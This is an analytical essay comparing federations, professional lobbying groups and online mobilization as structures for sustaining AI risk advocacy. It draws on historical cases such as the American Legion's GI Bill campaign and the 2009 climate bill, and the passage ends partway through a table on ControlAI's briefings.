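# Which organizational structures sustain long-term public advocacy on AI risk

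## Three ways to organize, and how to judge them

Public advocacy on AI risk is the effort to persuade governments, with the support of ordinary citizens, to limit artificial intelligence that could do harm on a very large scale. Some advocates want an international pause on the most advanced systems. Others want a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), or laws that hold companies responsible for damage their products cause. Most of these advocacy groups are new. PauseAI, one of the best known, began in 2023, and some of its American counterparts began only in 2026.

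Public sympathy is already broad, at least in the United States. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent think the technology is developing too quickly and only 8 percent too slowly. Majorities of both parties think it is developing too quickly (76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans), and 39 percent of adults trust neither party to handle AI well.

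Lawmakers can safely ignore worry that shows up only in polls, however. Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a guide from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that the public does not yet consider the issue important enough. Most people agree that AI is moving dangerously fast, but few put it near the top of their concerns, and politicians respond to what voters will remember at an election. Somebody has to turn the opinion into letters, meetings and votes, and keep doing so after news coverage moves on.

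That work may take many years, and it does not end when a rule takes effect. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A law is harder to undo than an order, but it can still be amended, underfunded or left unenforced. Advocates therefore need an organization that can win rules and last long enough to defend them.

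### The three forms

Four questions separate the main ways of organizing: who decides, who does the work, who pays, and what a supporter joins.

| | Federation | Professional advocacy group | Online mobilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chapters and a central body, each within its own powers | A director and a board | The few people who write the appeal |
| Who does the work | Mostly volunteers in chapters, often with some central staff | Paid staff | Large numbers of supporters, a few minutes at a time |
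| Who pays | Members and donors, sometimes with grants for the center | Foundations and individual donors | Small donors or a sponsoring organization |
| What a supporter joins | A chapter with its own leaders and activities | Usually nothing beyond a list of donors or readers | A mailing list, a petition or a statement |

The last row matters because it determines what a dissatisfied supporter can do. A chapter member can argue at the next meeting or offer to run things differently. A donor to a professional group can stop giving, and someone on an email list can ignore the next message. A federation isn't necessarily democratic, though. PauseAI's chapters run their own work, but its central office can withdraw their right to use the name.

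PauseAI is the clearest example of a federation in AI advocacy. Its national groups, in more than fifteen countries, share one demand, a pause under an international treaty. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a volunteer from one small chapter says that members email their representatives, compare the replies and go with newcomers to their first meeting with a politician, and that the global organization provides advice and materials.

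ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, is an example of the professional form. ControlAI (2026) reports a team of fewer than 15 people who brief lawmakers directly, and it asks donors to pay for more such staff.

Online mobilization includes petitions, mass emails and open statements such as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. Supporters have no obligations beyond endorsing the text. The organizations that have endorsed it range from the American Federation of Teachers to the Congress of Christian Leaders.

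In practice, groups mix these forms. ControlAI also runs online tools that more than 30,000 people have used to contact their lawmakers in Britain and the United States. PauseAI pays a small executive team. Humans in Control (2026), an American group that hopes to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election, runs both chapters and remote programs. Its paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* asked people to sign a demand online and then find or host a walkout on October 20, 2026. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a membership group, Firebell, that people would join by endorsing a statement that AI is an emergency. Joining this way is online mobilization, but members would also have a private forum and a growing set of guides to spreading the word, which might make them something closer to a club.

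A rough way to classify a mixed group is to ask what would still happen if its funding stopped for three months. If chapters would keep meeting and writing to their representatives, the group is mainly a federation, regardless of how many staff it pays. If the briefings would stop and nobody outside the office would notice for some weeks, it is a professional group with a mailing list. An online network would still have its list but might have nobody to write the next appeal.

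### Three measures

Advocates often call a group "strong" or "effective" without saying what they have observed. Three narrower measures are easier to check.

Durability is whether an organization still exists and can still act after a given number of years. Legal existence is too weak a test, since a group can keep its registration and website long after its last meeting. A better test is to fix the interval in advance, say ten years, and then check for signs of activity in the latest twelve months: a functioning leadership, a public event, a meeting with an official. For a federation, the test should also cover the chapters, because the central office can remain open after nearly all of them have closed.

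Political leverage is the ability to change what officials do. A group first gets access, through meetings. It may then affect the agenda, so that a parliament holds a debate or hearing it would not otherwise have held. Votes come next, then laws. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), about three staff in Britain took sixteen months to gather 125 parliamentary signatures on a statement about extinction risk and to bring about two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment to a government bill. These are gains in access and agenda-setting, but not yet a law. It is also unclear from the count alone how much would have happened anyway, since some lawmakers may have been uneasy about AI before anyone briefed them.

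Volunteer retention is the share of active volunteers who are still active after a stated period. To measure it, a group defines "active" (for example, at least one task or meeting in the past three months), lists everyone who qualifies on a certain day, and checks how many of them still qualify a year later. New recruits are excluded because they can hide departures. A chapter with 100 active volunteers in January and 100 the next January may have kept 90 of the original volunteers or only 20. The measure fits a federation best. For an online network, the nearest equivalent is the share of signers who take a second action within the year. Retention can't be measured in a staff-run group without volunteers.

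AI groups have little of this information so far. The PauseAI volunteer, who works in IT, finds advocacy metrics vaguer than the ones used at work and says the chapter is still setting up ways to track what its actions achieve. Humans in Control thinks it is too early to tell whether its volunteers will stay, take on responsibility and build teams that can continue without close help from staff.

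Durability and leverage can also favor different organizations, as with two American campaigns against alcohol. The Prohibition Party, founded in 1869, has run a candidate in every presidential election since 1872 and has never won as much as 3 percent of the vote. The Anti-Saloon League, which dates from the 1890s, put pressure on politicians of both main parties and did more than any other organization to bring about the constitutional ban on alcohol in 1919. The League dwindled after the country repealed the ban in 1933. A funder who judged the two only by durability would have chosen the party, which has had almost no leverage.

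### How long the struggle will last

How much weight durability deserves depends on a question that divides advocates: when will governments make the decisions that matter?

Some expect the answer within a few years at most. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, judges that the window for slowing AI down is probably short and that new money would be useful on a scale of weeks rather than months, but acknowledges that grassroots work takes time. Humans in Control, which Gates founded, has a somewhat longer timeline. It aims to influence the 2028 candidates so that the next president acts on AI safeguards in early 2029.

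In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable wants to build a base in 2026, form a coalition in 2027, press every candidate in 2028, and push a new president and Congress to legislate in the first hundred days of 2029. The plan calls for binding federal rules to be in place by January 1, 2030, and schedules nothing after that date.

The case for expecting AI risk advocacy to take decades rests mostly on the history of other advocacy campaigns. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but Congress didn't give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco products until 2009, forty-five years later. AI companies, like cigarette makers, have money and a strong interest in delaying regulation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because tobacco killed at a fairly steady rate during the debate. If AI advances as quickly as many advocates fear, a rule passed after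 forty-five years would be too late to prevent the harm.

Part of this disagreement comes from confusing when the decisive choice will be made with how long people must uphold it. Someone can expect the choice in 2029 and still foresee decades of work. Humans in Control's long-term aim is a verifiable international agreement that no company or country may develop superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that humans can control it. Such an agreement would have no natural end date, companies would look for exceptions, and each new government could withdraw.

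The remaining disagreement is about the pace of AI, and events could shift it either way. Wiblin expects that future accidents and misuse will cause sudden jumps in public concern, which would favor whichever groups are ready when they happen. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, considers the opposite shock, a fall of around 80 percent in the value or revenue of the leading AI companies within two years. One person who commented on his questions shared a 10 percent estimate of the likelihood from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and would have guessed higher. Such a crash would probably delay the most dangerous developments and so lengthen the campaign. It could also shrink advocates' budgets, since Chen suspects that major funders of AI safety have much of their wealth in AI.

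Several design choices depend on when a group expects the decisions it wants to influence. The clearest example is how much money to keep in reserve. A group that is sure of a decision by 2029 should spend nearly everything before then, while one that expects to be needed in 2045 has to save and find donors who will renew. The expected date also affects whether to train volunteer leaders. A new leader may take months to build a team, and a mass email could have produced thousands of messages in that time. Training is worthwhile only if there is time for those leaders to find and train others.

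Retention matters far more in a long campaign than in a short one. If a group keeps 70 percent of its volunteers each year, 49 of an original 100 remain after two years, which is enough to run an election campaign with some help from newcomers. After ten years, about 3 remain. At 90 percent a year, about 35 would remain after ten years. A group with a short horizon can tolerate heavy losses, but a group with a long one must either keep its volunteers or replace almost all of them every few years and teach the new ones what the old ones knew.

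How long a campaign is meant to last also affects its demand and its rules for choosing leaders. A slogan about one bill or one election can focus a short campaign, but a long campaign built on it loses its purpose once the vote is over. A founder can run a three-year campaign on personal authority, but a thirty-year campaign will have to replace its founder. Sometimes the change comes much sooner. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over from Gates as executive director of Humans in Control about seven months after the group began.

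A group that plans for three years but needs twenty will have spent its money and tired out its people before the main contest. If it plans for twenty years but has only three, it may still be training leaders when the vote takes place, and it will have no second attempt if the most worried advocates are right about AI. Humans in Control proposes building things that stay useful on either timeline, such as trained leaders and local relationships, and redirecting them to new targets as politics and technology change. This is sensible, but it does not settle how much of this year's budget to spend this year.

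### The groups nobody remembers

History offers more evidence about long campaigns than the short record of AI advocacy does, but that evidence is subject to survivorship bias. People remember the federations that lasted. Those that collapsed after two years left few archives, and historians seldom studied them, so a survey of famous federations will make this structure look sturdier than it is.

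A list of surviving organizations cannot show which form is more likely to last. Suppose citizens start 200 federations and 20 professional groups in the same decade, and ten of each still exist fifty years later. Someone who studied only the survivors would think the two forms equally durable, although 5 percent of the federations lasted and 50 percent of the professional groups did. These numbers are invented, and the real ones might favor either form.

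Advice about how to run a group is open to the same mistake. If nine of the ten surviving federations held monthly meetings, an organizer may conclude that monthly meetings keep a federation alive. But if 170 of the 190 dead ones also met every month, the meetings made no visible difference. The remedy is to start with a list from the time the groups were founded, such as an old directory or a register of associations, and find out what happened to every group on it. Where no such list exists, comparing the survivors with even a handful of failures is better than studying the survivors alone.

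Some early PauseAI groups have already ended when one or two key volunteers became busy or moved away. Readers are unlikely to hear much about such cases because a closed group has nobody left to report its closure. Most entries in Gates's November 2026 roundup of grassroots groups, for example, came from the groups themselves, and Gates warns that they were not independently checked.

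## Building a federation of chapters

Skocpol, Ganz and Munson (2000), in *A Nation of Organizers*, found that most voluntary groups in American history belonged to much larger organizations, contrary to the widespread belief that such groups were once small, local and separate from government. They used city directories, published by local companies, that listed clubs, lodges, unions and churches. Because these directories include many groups that later vanished, they partly correct for survivorship bias.

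The researchers began with the largest associations. They used reference books and histories to list every group, apart from churches and political parties, that might ever have enrolled 1 percent of American adults (or 1 percent of men or of women, for single-sex groups). Fifty-eight had reached that threshold, 46 of them before the 1940s, and the study concentrates on those 46. They include temperance societies, farmers' and veterans' groups, the Red Cross, the Ku Klux Klan and many fraternal orders, whose members met in lodges for ritual, company and mutual aid.

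Thirty-four of the 46 groups were federations with three levels: local chapters, state bodies and a national body, with elected representatives connecting them. Only six settled permanently on a national center with local branches and nothing in between. Some groups that started that way changed because members far from headquarters insisted on it. After New York clubwomen launched the General Federation of Women's Clubs in 1890, women in Maine and Utah set up state federations on their own and pressed the center to accept them.

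All 46 were successes, so they can't show how common federations were among ordinary groups. In the directories for 26 cities around 1910, an average of 78 percent of listed groups, counting churches and unions, belonged to a wider body, with a range from 63 percent in Boston to 94.5 percent in Rome, Georgia. The directories also show which groups lasted. In eight small cities between 1890 and 1920, 79 percent of churches appeared in at least three consecutive directories or in the last two, compared with 60 percent of chapters of the largest federations, 30 percent of chapters of smaller federations, and 19 percent of independent local groups. Much of the advantage was therefore associated with belonging to a very large federation, and a new AI federation would start small.

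### Why they copied the government

The three-level form developed between the 1820s and the 1840s, when most white men gained the vote and political parties began to organize them. Its most influential early user was the Odd Fellows, a fraternal order that English workingmen had brought to America. In the 1820s the members in Baltimore created a lodge for the state of Maryland and another for the whole United States, each legally separate from their own. They then made joining attractive to new lodges elsewhere by letting them form their own state bodies and send representatives to national meetings without becoming subordinate to Baltimore. The order's constitution echoed the wording of the US Constitution.

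The Civil War spread the model further. Both sides raised local volunteers, grouped them into state units and combined those into armies, so a generation learned how to organize on a national scale. Twenty-seven of the 46 giants date from the four decades after 1860, among them the Grange, a farmers' federation, and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol.

Skocpol and colleagues give two reasons for the copying. One is political leverage. Power in the United States is divided between Congress and the state legislatures, and a group with members at every level could put pressure on both. In 1881 the head of the Good Templars, a temperance order, explained that the liquor trade had local, state and national organizations, and that the order opposed each of them with its own lodges.

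That cannot be the whole explanation, because orders with no political aims adopted the same structure. The other reason is that founders facing a hard and unfamiliar task copied a model that everyone understood and respected. The Knights of Columbus, for example, began in New Haven as a Catholic men's group that priests closely supervised. When its leaders decided to compete nationally with Protestant orders, they switched to elected lay officers and state councils.

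Imitation weakens the case for federations somewhat. If nearly every ambitious founder copied the government's structure, most large associations would be federations whether or not the form worked better. Founders in the temperance movement, however, tried several structures. The American Temperance Society ran from the top down, lost its popular appeal and became a center for publishing and lobbying. The Washingtonians of the 1840s had loosely connected local groups, few rules and no state or national body, and they could not keep going after the initial enthusiasm passed. The Sons of Temperance (1842) and the Good Templars (1851) then combined the cause with lodges and elected officers at three levels, and both endured. This evidence is limited because it covers only a few organizations, and the later ones could learn from the earlier ones' mistakes. Still, the two simpler structures had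 a fair chance and failed in different ways.

### How the parts work together

A federation starts with someone who travels to set up chapters. Frances Willard of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union traveled constantly and started new groups wherever she went. But one leader can visit only so many towns, and hundreds or thousands of lesser-known organizers did most of this work.

One of them was David Royal, who had joined the Knights of Pythias, a fraternal order, in Delaware in 1868. The next year he moved to Minneapolis and found work building railway cars. Over the winter he promoted the order to his workmates, collected 13 names and wrote to its national head, Samuel Read, who sent blank forms and full instructions. Another newcomer to the city, Jacob Heisser, had also written to Read about starting a lodge, so Read put the two men in touch. In July 1870 Read came to Minneapolis for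 the founding meeting.

A chapter's members pay dues, and part of the money goes to the state and national bodies to pay for organizers and elected leaders' travel. State leaders who receive a share have a reason to found more chapters, although Skocpol and colleagues offer this as theory and did not measure it. Help also went back to the chapters. Officers forgave part of a chapter's dues in hard times, raised money when a meeting house burned down, and asked neighboring chapters to support a weak one. The early PauseAI groups that ended when one or two key volunteers moved away could have benefited from a neighboring chapter's support. But almost all federations that relied on dues struggled during the Great Depression, when members could not pay.

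Chapters also need officers. The largest federations had 15,000 to 17,000 chapters, and each chapter might need a dozen officers and committee leaders a year, or 192,000 people for a federation with 16,000 chapters. Skocpol, in The American Prospect, reports an estimate that 3 to 5 percent of American adults held leadership roles in the 20 largest federations in 1955. These people learned to run meetings, keep accounts and argue in public. The most able or ambitious could rise to district, state and national office, so whoever led the whole federation had usually spent years running its smaller parts.

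Chapters set the federation's policy through conventions. They send elected representatives to a state convention, and the state bodies send theirs to a national one, which decides what the federation will ask for. These decisions bind the officers who later negotiate with politicians. A convention that meets once a year can't vote on every amendment to an AI bill, so it has to agree on its aims in advance and trust a committee with the details.

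The middle tier of state bodies lets the federation deal with each state legislature, whose members care about voters in their own state. Federations usually required five to twelve chapters before chartering a state body, but they did not wait for a mass membership. Among 30 three-level federations with usable records, 11 had bodies in at least 60 percent of the states before they had enrolled 1 percent of adults. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union reached that spread by the early 1880s but did not enroll 1 percent of women until the late 1910s. Founders seem to have built the state level to recruit members, since state officers knew which towns to try next.

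A state level is useful to an American AI group because states can pass their own AI laws, as California did in 2025 with a law on the safety of the most advanced models. In a country with one strong parliament, the same reasoning would favor groups that match parliamentary constituencies, and copying the American structure would add little.

### From local post to federal law

The American Legion, which veterans of the First World War founded, used every part of this structure to pass the GI Bill of 1944. The law offered veterans of the Second World War education, loans and unemployment pay. Harry Colmery, who drafted it, had helped organize one of the first Legion chapters (called posts) in Utah. After moving to Kansas, he held leadership roles at his local post, in the state organization and then nationally, according to The American Legion (2015). He had also served as national commander,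 the federation's highest office.

By the autumn of 1943 the armed forces were discharging an estimated 75,000 sick and wounded soldiers a month, and many came home to almost no help. *The GI Bill*, the American Legion's own account, begins with the Legion's national convention in Omaha that September. Warren Atherton, the newly elected commander, formed a committee to write a single bill for all veterans, disabled or not. On November 26 he telegraphed the Legion's service officers, who helped veterans claim benefits, and asked for examples of veterans who had received little help. He had 1,536 within 24 hours. Three days after the telegram, he read cases aloud to members of Congress with some of the disabled veterans beside him.

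A lobbying office in Washington could not have produced those cases so fast. In the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Finance's *Veterans' Omnibus Bill* (1944), Atherton described the network that produced them as 300 full-time service officers, from the national office down to single posts, and several thousand volunteers. He also credited the survey with a War Department order that December, which let officials of the Veterans' Administration, the agency responsible for benefits, work inside military installations so that claims could start before a soldier went home. This is Atherton's account of his own success, but the order came within days of the survey's release.

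Colmery wrote the outline by hand in a Washington hotel room that December. He told the senators that the education section largely followed a bill by one of their colleagues, and that the states' role in it came from positions adopted at more than one Legion convention. When a senator asked about soldiers convicted by court-martial, Colmery gave only his personal view, explaining that he could not commit the Legion on the matter. Although he was a former national commander, he could speak for the members only on questions a convention had decided.

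Humanities' *How the GI Bill Became Law in Spite of Some Veterans' Groups* (2014) describes how the Legion then pressured Congress from a war room in Washington, with a chart of where every member stood. If a member wavered, Legion posts in that member's district sent large numbers of telegrams and letters. The Legion also publicized the bill on a scale that few volunteer groups could match, with short films in movie theaters, 400 radio spots and the support of the Hearst newspapers.

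The Senate passed the bill unanimously in March 1944. The House passed its own version in May, after John Rankin, the committee chairman and one of the bill's sponsors, had long delayed it. Rankin, a segregationist, objected to giving Black veterans the same benefits as white ones. In June the negotiators from the two chambers deadlocked over which agency should help veterans find jobs. John Gibson, the congressman whose vote could break the tie, was ill at home in Georgia. The Legion found him overnight with the help of telephone operators and local radio stations, and got him onto a flight to Washington in time to vote. Roosevelt signed the law on June 22.

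It is unclear how much of this was the Legion's doing. Roosevelt had proposed education and training for veterans in 1943, months before Colmery's draft, and the notes to *The Creation of the G.I. Bill of Rights of 1944* (Mettler 2005) trace government planning on the subject back to 1942. The senator who chaired the hearings was also one of the Legion's founders. On the other hand, four rival veterans' organizations opposed the Legion's approach, fearing that helping all veterans would leave less for disabled ones. One of them, the Veterans of Foreign Wars, now calls its own part in the law's passage "instrumental" on its website.

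Skocpol (1997), in *Building Community Top-down or Bottom-up?*, argues that the GI Bill would never have been so inclusive without the American Legion. This is plausible, because the Legion's draft added loans for homes, farms and businesses to the president's request and kept everything in one bill that was hard to split up. The Legion did not originate the idea of educating veterans, but it was responsible for much of the law's breadth and probably for how quickly it passed. The breadth mattered, since Mettler reports that 51 percent of veterans used the education and training benefits.

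The Legion then remained active to defend the benefits it had won. *Veterans as a Social Movement* recounts how the Legion's members and leaders defeated every proposal on veterans from the First Hoover Commission, which Congress created in 1947 to make the government more efficient. The law had also helped the Legion recruit new members, who gained from the benefits they were defending.

An AI federation could copy the Legion's case collection, conventions and letters from home districts, but its demand would be different. The Legion asked Congress to spend money on soldiers in the middle of a war, and its own members would benefit. AI advocates ask lawmakers to restrain a rich industry to protect everyone, including people who will never know they were protected. The case shows how a federation can turn local knowledge into political pressure, but it is weak evidence about whether that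 pressure would work against determined companies.

### What the old federations had that an AI group lacks

Many of the old federations shut people out. In The American Prospect, Skocpol calls the traditional fellowship groups usually racist and closed to one sex. This was wrong, but it may also have helped hold members together. Skocpol notes that separate roles for men and women gave huge numbers of people a shared identity across regions and classes. An AI group that wants members of every background would need another basis for loyalty. The Good Templars suggest this is possible, since they became one of the 46 giants while admitting women on equal terms and accepting Black members, some of whom won office.

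Fraternal orders also offered material benefits, and many sold insurance. No AI group offers such benefits. Their absence may matter less than it seems, since hundreds of insurance orders appeared between 1880 and 1920 and many soon went broke. Fellowship is harder to replace. People joined a lodge for company or recreation and became interested in public questions later, whereas a modern cause group mostly recruits people who already know what they think. This is a serious limit for AI groups because public worry is broad but shallow, so a chapter that appeals only to the committed will draw on a small part of the sympathetic public.

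One possible model is the Legion's service officers, who gave veterans practical help unrelated to lobbying and, in doing so, gathered evidence for the Legion's lobbying. An AI chapter might offer advice to parents about chatbots, or to workers whose employers are bringing in AI. This would leave less time for lobbying lawmakers, though, and it might attract people who want only the advice.

People have also become less likely to join organizations, and membership federations have declined since the 1960s. But McCarthy (2005), in *Persistence and Change Among Nationally Federated Social Movements*, found that around 2000 about a quarter of local social movement organizations in the United States still belonged to national ones. Most of these affiliates worked to involve people in collective action. This share isn't directly comparable to the 78 percent in the old directories, which counted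 churches and lodges, and it doesn't measure how many people each affiliate involved. It does show that activists were still organizing in federations decades after the decline began.

National ties are also common among the smallest groups. Andrews and Edwards (2011) surveyed environmental organizations in North Carolina and found that groups focused on a neighborhood, city or county were more likely to have a national affiliation than groups working across a region or the state.

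The Democratic Socialists of America is a current example of a self-funded political federation, with formal membership, a constitution and elected leaders. Purucker (2026), who studied the organization from within, found a core of intense activists and a much larger number of members who belong only on paper. Purucker argues that it has failed to develop a middle level for members who are effective without giving up their evenings. People will evidently still join a political federation and pay dues. But the old lodges were better at giving ordinary members a modest job, and an AI federation would have to do the same if it wanted more than a few activists in each city.

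### Growing by adding chapters

Historical membership records from Sweden bear on whether organizers should enlarge existing chapters or start new ones. The records cover virtually all local organizations in the temperance, free church (Protestant congregations outside the state church) and trade union movements between 1881 and 1940, 29,193 organizations in all. In two of the three movements, the average local organization hardly grew after its founding. In all three, after accounting for groups' initial size, changes in total membership depended more on the number of groups and the competition around them than on any group's ability to expand.

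An average can hide a few chapters that grew and others that shrank. Even a chapter whose size stays flat has to recruit. If it has 20 volunteers and keeps 70 percent of them each year, it must find six new ones annually. A federation of 50 such chapters has 1,000 members, and if chapters stay the same size, it needs 500 of them to reach 10,000. Few Swedish groups doubled in size, and even if all 50 chapters did, the federation would have only 2,000 members.

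A federation that wants to grow must therefore keep founding chapters. If groups tend to stay near their starting size, an organizer may also do better to spend another month gathering 25 people for the first meeting than to announce a chapter with six. The Swedish figures do not prove this, since groups that started large may have been in larger towns.

Hedström, Sandell and Stern (2000), in *Mesolevel Networks and the Diffusion of Social Movements*, tested whether traveling organizers cause new groups to form. Sweden's Social Democratic Party sent speakers around the country, and its yearbooks recorded where they went. For each year from 1894 to 1911, the researchers estimated the odds that a party group would form in each district that didn't yet have one, adjusting for factors such as the number of industrial workers and union members. They estimated that the odds were a little over 50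 percent higher when a district had received twice as many visits the previous year.

They found that visits made the most difference where there were few workers or unions, the opposite of what they had expected. In places with strong unions, a party group would often form without outside help. The agitators tended to choose difficult districts, so the result is unlikely to come from their picking places that were about to organize anyway. The effect of visits faded over the years as people everywhere learned what the party was and how to start a group.

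Agitators also carried news, and a district was more likely to start a group if its visitor had recently been in places that already had one. In a simulation by Hedström and colleagues, the party took 26 rounds to cover mainland Sweden when it could spread only between neighboring districts. Adding three well-chosen long-distance links cut this to 13. Real groups do not spread so automatically, but research on the Swedish railways also suggests that travel mattered. Melander (2020) found that well-connected municipalities were more likely to have a local movement, that membership then grew faster there, and that the arrival of passengers, not freight, accounted for the effect.

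An AI group with money for two organizers should probably send them first to places with no chapter and no obvious network to build on. Cities with many worried AI researchers may organize without help. It is unclear how much of an agitator's value the internet now provides. Someone in a small town can read about a distant chapter's success the same evening, which a Swedish farmworker in 1900 could not do. But reading about it is still very different from having a visitor in the room ask who will host the next meeting.

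## Running a professional advocacy group without a membership

An advocacy group can also do without chapters and members. The sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald explained how in papers published in 1973 and 1977. They thought a movement's growth depended on its supply of money, time and skilled work, because there was nearly always enough anger to support one. Most scholars of protest had assumed that a movement grows when enough people become angry enough. As Americans grew richer and foundations gave more, organizers could get money, time and skilled work from outside the group that was suffering.

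They called the result a professional movement organization. Its leaders work full time, and much of its money comes from people who will not benefit directly. It speaks for a large group of people but has few members, or has them only on paper. *Replacing Members with Managers?* (Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner, 2011) gives the standard example as the Children's Defense Fund, which the lawyer Marian Wright Edelman founded in 1973. Its paid staff study the needs of poor children and lobby for them in Washington. AI risk fits the model well, because nearly everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe but few people have a personal grievance that would bring them to a meeting.

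The form's main strengths come from having no members to consult or recruit. A director can accept an amendment the afternoon it is proposed, whereas Harry Colmery could speak for the American Legion only on questions that a convention had decided. Someone who works on one bill all year learns details that a volunteer with another job rarely has time to learn. The work also continues when few people volunteer, as long as the staff are paid. But McCarthy and Zald thought that donors who never meet one another have little to hold them to the cause, which makes their money a less stable source of income.

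### Did managers replace members?

Skocpol, whose research showed how federations trained citizens to lead, became the best-known critic of professional advocacy groups. She argued that American civic life had shifted from membership groups to professionally managed ones. *Voice and Inequality*, her 2004 address to political scientists, reports that the number of national associations grew from about 6,000 in 1960 to about 23,000 in 1990, while unions and the old fellowship federations shrank. Many of the new groups had no members, and others recruited supporters by mail and seldom had chapters.

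Skocpol thinks educated Americans led the move away from membership associations. From the 1920s to 1960, at least four-fifths of Massachusetts state senators said they belonged to lodges, veterans' groups or similar associations. After 1965 they listed advocacy groups and nonprofit boards instead. One loss was contact between classes. Gordon Silverstein, reviewing Skocpol's book on the subject in Washington Monthly, retells her story that President Harding's chauffeur inducted him into the Moose, a fraternal order. A donor to a professional group doesn't meet its director this way, and the director doesn't need to persuade the donor's neighbors.

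This criticism claims that groups without members pushed out groups with members, and that ordinary people lost influence as a result. Walker and colleagues tested the first claim by tracing 4,832 groups through the public affairs section of the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, a directory of national organizations, in its editions from 1968 to 2003. These editions include many groups that later closed. Over 96 percent of the 4,832 never switched between having members and having none.

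Advocacy groups with and without members grew at about the same rate, so memberless groups were not taking over. Groups with members made up between 59 and 69 percent of the total throughout, and the memberless share peaked in 1968, before the large wave of new advocacy groups.

The researchers also tested whether existing memberless groups reduced the founding of membership groups. They counted the groups founded each year from 1965 to 1997 in three fields (peace, women's issues and human rights) and compared these counts with the number of groups of each form that already existed. They adjusted for congressional hearings, news coverage, federal funds and personal income. In peace and human rights, having more memberless groups predicted more new membership groups. In women's issues, there was weak evidence that memberless groups reduced the founding of membership groups, but only before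 1978. In all three fields, having more membership groups predicted more new memberless ones.

These estimates rest on only 33 years of data per field and eight predictors, so their exact size means little. The steady shares are stronger evidence, and they suggest that funding an AI lobbying office doesn't prevent chapters from forming. But counting organizations doesn't measure how many people take part. A federation with a million members counts the same as a club with 200, so Skocpol could still be right that citizens lost influence. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot settle whether membership itself has become shallower, though they found that the share of membership groups with any chapters rose from about 21 percent in 1974 to over 40 percent in 1998.

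The professional groups had larger budgets but did not last longer. Their median budget was about $319,000, compared with $100,000 for groups of individual members. Among groups that had disappeared from the directory, those without members had lasted 19.4 years on average and those with individual members 21.9 years. The directory missed many small groups that closed early, and if most of those depended on volunteers, a fuller list would make the professional form look better. Still, salaries protect a group against a shortage of volunteers but not against donors losing interest. When the Cold War ended, the number of peace groups fell by 39 percent in nine years, and groups with and without members declined together.

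### The climate bill of 2009

Professional advocates ran one of their largest campaigns for a law to limit American greenhouse gas emissions through cap and trade. Under this policy, the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit within that limit. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) examines why the campaign failed when a health insurance law, also large and bitterly contested, passed in the same Congress.

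The US Climate Action Partnership was the main new organization behind the climate bill. It brought together more than two dozen company heads and the leaders of large environmental groups. Participants paid $100,000 a year and sent their chief executives to negotiate. In January 2009 the partnership published a detailed plan, and in June the House of Representatives passed a bill by 219 votes to 212. That August, activists from the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, filled lawmakers' public meetings. Opponents' advertisements warned that the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year. Negotiations in the Senate broke down repeatedly, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader abandoned the bill without a vote.

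Skocpol argues that the bargaining was unequal from the start. A company could help write the plan and still lobby against it through its trade association. The environmental leaders had no other strategy, so they kept making concessions. When the Senate talks faltered, no network of local groups was ready to push for the bill or for an alternative.

The campaign did try to reach the public. Al Gore's climate organization spent an estimated $80 million to $100 million a year, and another group sent about 200 organizers to 28 states after the House vote. But their advertisements asked people to support action in general and said little about what the bill would do for them. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of respondents said they understood the term "cap and trade."

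The health campaign spent far less on new organizing. Health Care for America Now had $47 million over two years, $27 million of it from one foundation, and used it to connect existing unions and community groups in the states. In January 2010 the Democrats lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and with it the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster (a minority's power to block a bill by refusing to end debate). The network kept pressing Democrats in their home districts. It gave up its favorite provision, a government insurance plan, so that the rest could pass, and the bill became law in March. The campaign relied on professionals as well as volunteers. Paid staff and foundation money built the network, and the staff could call on organizations that had their own members.

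Eric Pooley, whose reporting Skocpol had used, disputed her conclusions in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. By then he worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of the partnership. Pooley argued that the partnership was the main reason the bill passed the House, that its members never meant it to work alone, and that the opportunity after the 2008 election was too brief to build a grassroots movement. He also blamed the recession, oil money and President Obama's decision to put health care first. The journalist David Roberts, in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, thought the bill would have passed without the filibuster, or if the recession had come at another time. Mother Jones' *Is Cap and Trade To Blame* blamed the 60-vote rule, Republican obstruction and the economy.

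Skocpol answers the recession argument well by pointing out that the health bill passed during the same recession. Her comparison deals less well with the Senate's rules. Democrats and their allies supplied all 60 votes for the health bill in December 2009, and later finished it through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. The climate bill was always going to lose Democrats from coal and oil states (44 Democrats opposed it in the House), so it needed Republicans, who were moving away from it. Skocpol herself calls the defeat unsurprising on these grounds, and a better network might not have won the missing votes.

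Her analysis is more convincing about what happened as the bill faltered, when nobody could force a vote or rally support for a simpler measure. Roberts disagrees about the causes but accepts that a small, intense constituency influences politicians more than broad support in polls does. AI advocates have broad support, but so far little of it is intense.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has tested what a small professional staff can achieve on AI. Unlike the climate partnership, it does not negotiate its demands with the companies it wants to restrain. Its staff write to lawmakers they have never met, offer a briefing on the risk of extinction, and ask them to sign a public statement. They then ask those who sign to speak out or act in parliament. The British statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, a smaller commitment than the ban on superintelligence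 that ControlAI wants.

| Country | Staff briefing lawmakers | Contacts reported | Public supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, to May 2026 | About 3 | More than 160 meetings | 125 |
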